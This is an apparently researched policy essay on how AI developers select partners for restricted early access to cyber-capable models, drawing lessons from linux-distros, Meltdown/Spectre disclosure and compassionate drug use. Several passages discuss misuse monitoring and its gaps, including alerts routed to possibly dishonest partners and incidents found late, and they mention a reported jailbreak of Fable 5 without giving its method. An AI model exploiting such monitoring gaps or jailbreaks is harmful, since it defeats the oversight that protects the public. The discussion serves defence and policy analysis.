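The White House's published text of Executive Order 14409 makes federal agencies' access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk (the danger that an employee will misuse their position). The next clause, on choosing trusted partners, contains no such requirements. A company could therefore hold the same model under looser rules than the National Security Agency, unless the developer's contract or the government's unpublished framework adds similar requirements.

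Some of these protections are easier for a small nonprofit to afford than others. The table gives rough judgements for a nonprofit with three paid staff that maintains open-source software.

| Protection | What it mainly prevents | Can the nonprofit afford it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Impostors | Yes, for a few hours of paperwork |
| Two or three named users, each with a physical security key | Stolen and shared logins | Yes, for perhaps a hundred dollars |
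| Limits on use, set by the developer | Bulk copying of answers | Yes, the developer does the work |
| Logs that the developer checks | Misuse by staff or thieves | Yes, but it gives up some privacy |
| Logs that the nonprofit checks | The same | Rarely, because somebody has to watch them |
| Background checks | Dishonest staff | Sometimes, though volunteers abroad are hard to check |
| Unlimited liability for damage | Carelessness | No |

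The last row refers to the uncapped liability in OpenAI's terms. OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause, but not charities. The nonprofit does have one advantage, since its three people have far fewer logins to protect than a bank's security department.

### Who reads the logs?

A developer needs some record of what people ask the model to catch misuse, but defenders' questions are often secret. A bank that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its payment system leaves a record of those flaws. If the developer stores such records, an attacker who breaks into its systems could find many partners' weaknesses in one place.

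Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that the policy caused real problems with customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses objected because the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. In September 2026, Anthropic dropped the requirement and announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way to monitor use without retaining customers' data.

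Anthropic's replacement lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. When the automatic checks flag something, the alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

Sending misuse alerts to the partner should work well for a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee and has people on duty to read them. It works badly for a nonprofit that has nobody to read them. It also fails if the partner itself is dishonest, because the alerts go to the organisation that is misusing the model. A developer that relies on this system has to be more careful about which partners it admits.

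Even a developer's own logs help only if someone searches them well. Anthropic found three of its four test incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### Should developers exclude people by nationality?

The US government used a much blunter protection on 12 June 2026, when it issued an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might gain access to the models.

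US officials already had doubts about SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, because of its alleged ties to China. The company had joined Glasswing in early June. Anthropic removed it at once when the White House asked, Tom's Hardware reports. SK Telecom had only seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but its parent, SK Group, has large semiconductor and energy interests there. SK Telecom denied having any connections to China, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*.

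Officials reportedly also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Fable 5 jailbreak. Fortune (2026) notes that it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

There is a reasonable argument for considering nationality. A foreign government can pressure its own citizens, especially those with family at home, and a software company would struggle to find out. A ban based on nationality doesn't require the company to identify who is under pressure.

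But the order covered Canadians as well as Russians. Just Security explains that the Commerce Department often sends companies private letters restricting exports, but these usually concern specific customers. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and shut out its American users too. Security experts and company leaders protested that the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

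The order may also have exceeded the government's powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An earlier rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights but not the use of a model through a service. Congress was considering a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

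The government soon stopped excluding foreign staff at organisations it trusted. Semafor reports that Lutnick's exemption of 26 June covered foreign employees of both the approved institutions and Anthropic.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes checking people according to the harm they could do. Most of an AI company's employees would need only a basic check. Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would need a review of their foreign contacts, travel and finances. The few who could move the weights or switch off safeguards would need the strictest vetting. Developers could apply the same scale to partners' staff, few of whom can access the weights.

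Even US arms export rules don't bar access because of nationality alone, although the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that AI companies may have to keep Chinese employees away from tests designed to draw out information about weapons, but argues that this doesn't justify keeping them away from the models altogether, since about 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

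## What would a defensible selection procedure look like?

A developer can use vetting to exclude unsuitable candidates, but needs another way to decide which of the rest should go first. A defensible procedure would let a rejected organisation find out which rule it failed, and let outsiders check whether the developer applied that rule to everyone. No large AI programme has clearly done both. People in software security and medicine have dealt with the same problem for longer, and some of their solutions would cost an AI developer very little.

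### What eight programmes disclosed

A dash in this table means that nothing of the kind seems to be public, so a few dashes may be wrong where a programme published something obscure.

| Programme | Criteria | Partners' names | Terms | Ties to the developer | Way to apply or appeal | Results | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 preview, 2022 | – | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
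| OpenAI Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Yes | – | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | – |
| Sora artists, 2024 | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly | – |
| Project Glasswing, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 | – | – | Partly | – | – | – | Partly |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, 2026 | Partly | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Cyber Verification Program, October 2026 | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
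| OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026 | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly |

End dates are missing most often, followed by ties to the developer. OpenAI disclosed its ties unusually well for the DALL·E 2 preview by giving the number of its "company friends" in a public document. The last two programmes are too new to have many results.

Four of the eight took applications, but none seems to have let a rejected applicant appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic lets people reapply to its Cyber Verification Program after a week, which helps a firm that forgot a document but not one that thinks Anthropic misjudged its application.

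Programmes that take applications tend to publish their selection criteria but name few of the partners they choose, while invitation-only programmes tend to name their partners but publish few criteria. Outsiders need both the criteria and the names to check whether a developer followed its own rules.

### The linux-distros list

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, comes in many versions, called distributions, that share much of their code. If a researcher published a flaw in that code without warning, attackers would learn about it at the same time as the people who have to fix it. The linux-distros mailing list lets the researcher tell the distributions' security teams privately first.

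In 2025 the list had 21 members. They included Amazon, Microsoft and Red Hat, but also volunteer projects such as Debian and Arch Linux. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out nine entry rules, including these:

- The distribution has users outside its own organisation.
- For at least a year, it has publicly released fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming known.
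- It will do a share of the list's work, such as testing other people's patches.
- Somebody already on the list, or active for years in the public security forum, vouches for its representative.

The selection procedure includes a rule about quick fixes because a week's notice does little for users whose distribution takes months to repair flaws. Glasswing's published benchmark covered how many people an attack could affect, but not how quickly a partner fixes flaws.

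The vouching rule favours people with connections, much as OpenAI's early DALL·E 2 preview did. But applicants make their case on a public forum, where anyone can question it. CIQ, which supports Rocky Linux, applied in 2023 and is now a member. Rocky Linux is a rebuild of Red Hat's distribution, and the rules require a rebuild to explain how early notice would help it release fixes sooner. In the debate, which Linderud (2023) joined in *linux-distros list membership application*, one participant asked whether other projects would already have applied if they had security teams able to keep the secrets.

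Members can keep a flaw secret for at most 14 days, preferably fewer than seven. They may use the information only to fix their own distribution or, in rare cases, to protect the systems its users depend on most. They can't share it with the rest of their company, so Microsoft's Linux team can't warn Microsoft's customers. A member that leaks a secret must report the leak at once, investigate it and explain how it will prevent another. When the secrecy ends, the person who reported the flaw must publish enough detail for non-members to fix it too.

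Openwall also publishes data on how well the time limit works. Members handled 139 secret reports between January and October 2026, and half became public on the forum within 6.7 days, according to Openwall (2026). A few took much longer than 14 days, though some of those flaws had already become public elsewhere. The longest took 58 days and appeared under the heading "AI slop". The finder of Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take over a machine on all major distributions, asked for five days of secrecy, but the flaw became public in less than four hours.

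AI may be making such secrets harder to keep. The list received 91 reports in the first seven months of 2026, up from 44 in the same months of 2025 (Openwall, 2025). In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports to the projects he works on, including the cloud software OpenStack. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with AI, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. He was asking colleagues for their views and presented no data, but the growing number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger also suggests that others can rediscover these flaws.

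An AI developer couldn't copy the 14-day limit, because a linux-distros member learns about one flaw at a time, while a Glasswing partner had a tool that could find thousands. The larger risk also calls for more vetting than a colleague's recommendation. But a developer could publish entry rules and statistics like Openwall's without telling attackers anything useful.

### Who heard early about Meltdown and Spectre

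Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in almost all modern computer chips. They can let a program read passwords and other secrets from memory it isn't supposed to access. Researchers at Google and elsewhere discovered them independently, and the chip makers learned of them in June 2017. Google's team usually gives companies 90 days to release patches, but this time agreed to wait until 9 January 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. The news came out six days early, after outsiders noticed developers preparing patches for what looked like a serious chip flaw.

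By then Microsoft, Google and Amazon had been able to protect their cloud customers. Joyent, a smaller cloud company owned by Samsung, hadn't been told. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) quotes Joyent's chief technology officer, Bryan Cantrill, complaining that "other folks had a six-month head start." The US Department of Homeland Security learned about the flaws from the news.

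The Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo already knew about Spectre and Meltdown. A Senate committee later confirmed that Huawei did too, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, told the Wall Street Journal it was a "near certainty" that the Chinese government had found out. He based this on how closely the government monitors such communications, not on a known leak. Alibaba called the idea baseless.

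Intel replied that it had planned to brief others, including the US government, before 9 January. This is a poor excuse, because Intel had known for about six months. A company that waits until the last week to brief a government will be too late if the news leaks a week early. According to MeriTalk, only IBM told the Senate committee that it had contacted the US government before the news broke.

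Late notice also leaves less time for testing. The chairmen of two congressional committees warned that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, 2018). Testing mattered for Spectre and Meltdown because one round of updates made computers restart and another patch introduced a new flaw.

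It was reasonable to tell the largest cloud companies first, since their customers share machines and were especially exposed. But Joyent had the same kind of exposure, and no public rule explained why Alibaba was told and Joyent wasn't. Singh made a similar complaint about Oracle's absence from Glasswing's launch list. The worry about China also came up again in 2026, with SK Telecom. A neutral coordinator might have caught both problems in 2017, but none of the seven companies that answered Congress had contacted the two main American coordinators beforehand.

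### How medicine weighs need and fairness

Expanded access, or compassionate use, lets a seriously ill patient take an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. According to Stanford University, the US Food and Drug Administration allows this only if the patient has a serious or life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative, the possible benefit justifies the risk, and the treatment won't interfere with trials of the drug.

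The condition about alternatives would be useful for AI. A company that could find most of its flaws with a public model has a weaker claim to early access than one that couldn't.

These conditions establish who is eligible, but not who goes first when the drug is scarce. The manufacturer can decide that and doesn't have to justify a refusal, as *An analysis of common ethical justifications for compassionate use programs* points out. According to Mullard, manufacturers typically made these decisions ad hoc, and personal connections or a social media campaign could sway them.

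U.S. law requires a company developing a drug for a serious disease to publish a contact, a procedure for requesting the drug before it is approved, its general criteria for judging requests, and how long it expects to take to acknowledge them. The company can still refuse every request and change its policy at any time. An AI developer could publish the same information about early access to its models on a single web page.

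In 2015, Johnson & Johnson asked New York University to set up an independent committee to advise on which patients should receive an experimental bone-marrow cancer drug. The committee had ten members, including doctors, ethicists and patient representatives, and three of them voted each week. Members did not see patients' names, race or country, and the committee promised a recommendation within five business days. The company made the final decision but consistently followed the committee's advice.

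The committee is not fully independent. Johnson & Johnson pays for its staff, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*, although the chair and deputy chair of the original project were unpaid and had no vote. Unlike many of OpenAI's red teamers, members can publish what they learn.

The committee rejected two simpler methods. First come, first served would have favoured patients whose doctors followed new drugs closely, and a lottery would have ignored how likely each patient was to benefit.

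Novartis held a lottery for 100 doses of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for children with a muscle-wasting disease that can be fatal. An independent ethics committee helped design it, according to The Scientist. Children who weren't picked stayed in the draw as long as they remained medically eligible, but a French patient organisation called the scheme cruel, Medical Xpress (2019) reports. *Allocation of single-use drugs in children in global compassionate use programs* argues that a lottery should be the last resort. It suggests Novartis could have considered urgency, the chance of success and the treatments available in each child's country.

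*Ethics framework for treatment use of investigational drugs* (Borysowski and Górski, 2020) also recommends ranking patients by likely harm and benefit, regardless of wealth or connections. Its eight requirements include an independent review of each request and publication of the results.

A developer can't choose early partners by their own need alone, because a partner's repairs mostly protect other people and a leak mostly hurts other people. This differs from giving a patient a drug, where the patient takes most of the risk and gets most of the benefit.

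### A scoring example

Suppose a developer has one early-access place left and three candidates. The numbers are invented, and counts of people are in millions. The benefit of admitting a candidate is the number of people it reaches times the added chance that they get a fix before an attack. The developer then subtracts the expected harm, which is the chance that the candidate leaks its access times the number of people a leak would harm.

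| Candidate | People reached | Added chance of a fix | Benefit | Chance of a leak | Score if a leak harms 50 | Score if a leak harms 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 1% | 4.5 | 0 |
| Hospital software vendor | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | 3% | 6.5 | −7 |
| Volunteer maintainers | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 5% | 37.5 | 15 |

The cloud company gains little from early access because its security team would probably find many of the flaws anyway. The maintainers rank first in both cases, but the cloud company and the hospital vendor swap ranks. Those two tie if a leak would harm 150 million people. Above about 267 million, admitting the hospital vendor does more harm than good.

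The maintainers' lead depends heavily on their 0.2 chance of a fix. If they have nobody to write and test repairs, that chance might be 0.02. Their benefit would then fall from 40 to 4 and their score to 1.5, the lowest of the three, even though a leak from them would do less harm. This is plausible, given how few of the flaws reported to open-source projects have been fixed. Paying somebody to write repairs could matter more than choosing a different partner.

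Better security can also change the ranking. If the developer helped the hospital vendor cut its chance of a leak from 3% to 1%, the vendor's score, assuming the more harmful leak, would rise from −7 to 3, above the cloud company's 0.

Anthropic published a rough figure for only one of these inputs, the number of people a Glasswing partner reached. A strict minimum of 100 million people would admit the cloud company and exclude the hospital vendor, even though the vendor scores higher whenever a leak would harm fewer than 150 million people. Programmes rarely publish the other inputs, so an outsider can't tell whether a surprising choice reflects favouritism or just a pessimistic view of leaks.

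A developer shouldn't publish each partner's chance of a leak, because that would show attackers where to start. It could safely publish how much harm it expects from a leak and how it judges whether a partner will fix what it finds. The scores would still be rough, because two candidates may reach the same people and a second leak does less damage if attackers already have the model.

### Which reforms are worth the cost?

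The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Reform | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A few days, once | Low | Impostors can tailor their applications |
| Disclosure of ties | Very low | May reveal partners or contracts | Very low |
| Reserved places or lotteries | Low | Very low | High if winners skip the security checks |
| Outside panel | Days for each decision | More people know about the model | More people hold partners' details |
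| Appeals | Days or weeks for the rejected applicant | Reasons may reveal intelligence | Impostors learn which checks they failed |
| Fixed end date | Low, though it may rush partners | Attackers learn the schedule | High if safeguards aren't ready |

**Published criteria** offer the most benefit for the least effort. The 28 organisations that signed the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation want the US government to publish its standards for reviewing models, and the EU's code already asks developers to publish how they choose some evaluators. But the criteria have to be specific enough to compare two candidates. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would next prioritise essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. A water company could tell that it was in a favoured group, but not what would put it ahead of another water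 company. A developer can publish its criteria and still keep its methods for catching impostors private.

**Disclosure of ties** is nearly as easy. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover conflicts of interest, but no one seems to have made a detailed proposal for defenders or business customers. A developer that won't name its partners could still publish how many of them are investors, suppliers or large customers. This wouldn't remove a conflict, but outsiders could see whether the share of partners with such ties was growing.

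**Reserved places and lotteries** have better-known advocates in medicine than in AI. A developer could reserve a tenth of its places for organisations it has never done business with. A lottery makes sense only among candidates that have passed the security checks and have nearly equal scores. Such near-ties may be common when the estimates are this rough. A lottery would also produce better evidence of the model's effect on security. Mosk had to compare firms that Anthropic had chosen with firms it hadn't, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. If a lottery decided between similar firms, a later difference in their security would more likely be due to the model.

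*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* supported using an **outside panel** in 2021, when it recommended that a neutral body decide which researchers get access. Johnson & Johnson's committee shows that a panel can do its work within five business days, which is short compared with the eight weeks between Glasswing's first two groups. A panel couldn't review thousands of applications to OpenAI, so it would do better to set the rules and hear the difficult cases. Ideally, someone other than the developer would pay for it.

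**Appeals** could go to the same panel. The closest existing proposal is Longpre and colleagues' call for independent reviewers to vouch for researchers. An appeal shouldn't delay access for partners already chosen, and the panel would sometimes have to see evidence that the applicant isn't allowed to see. That is still better than having the company review its own refusal.

**Fixed end dates** are the hardest to get right. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes a standard search period for software makers, perhaps 90 days. OpenAI didn't want government-approved previews to become a long-term default. But a developer that promised to release a dangerous model on a certain day might have to either break its promise or release the model without adequate safeguards.

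It would be safer to set a fixed date for reviewing the restrictions, and to review them earlier if anyone can download a comparable model. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to justify its limits on Mythos again around the end of August 2026, when GLM-5.3's weights were due. It might have had a good reason to keep them, since the release of one dangerous model doesn't justify releasing another, but the organisations still waiting for access would have heard that reason.
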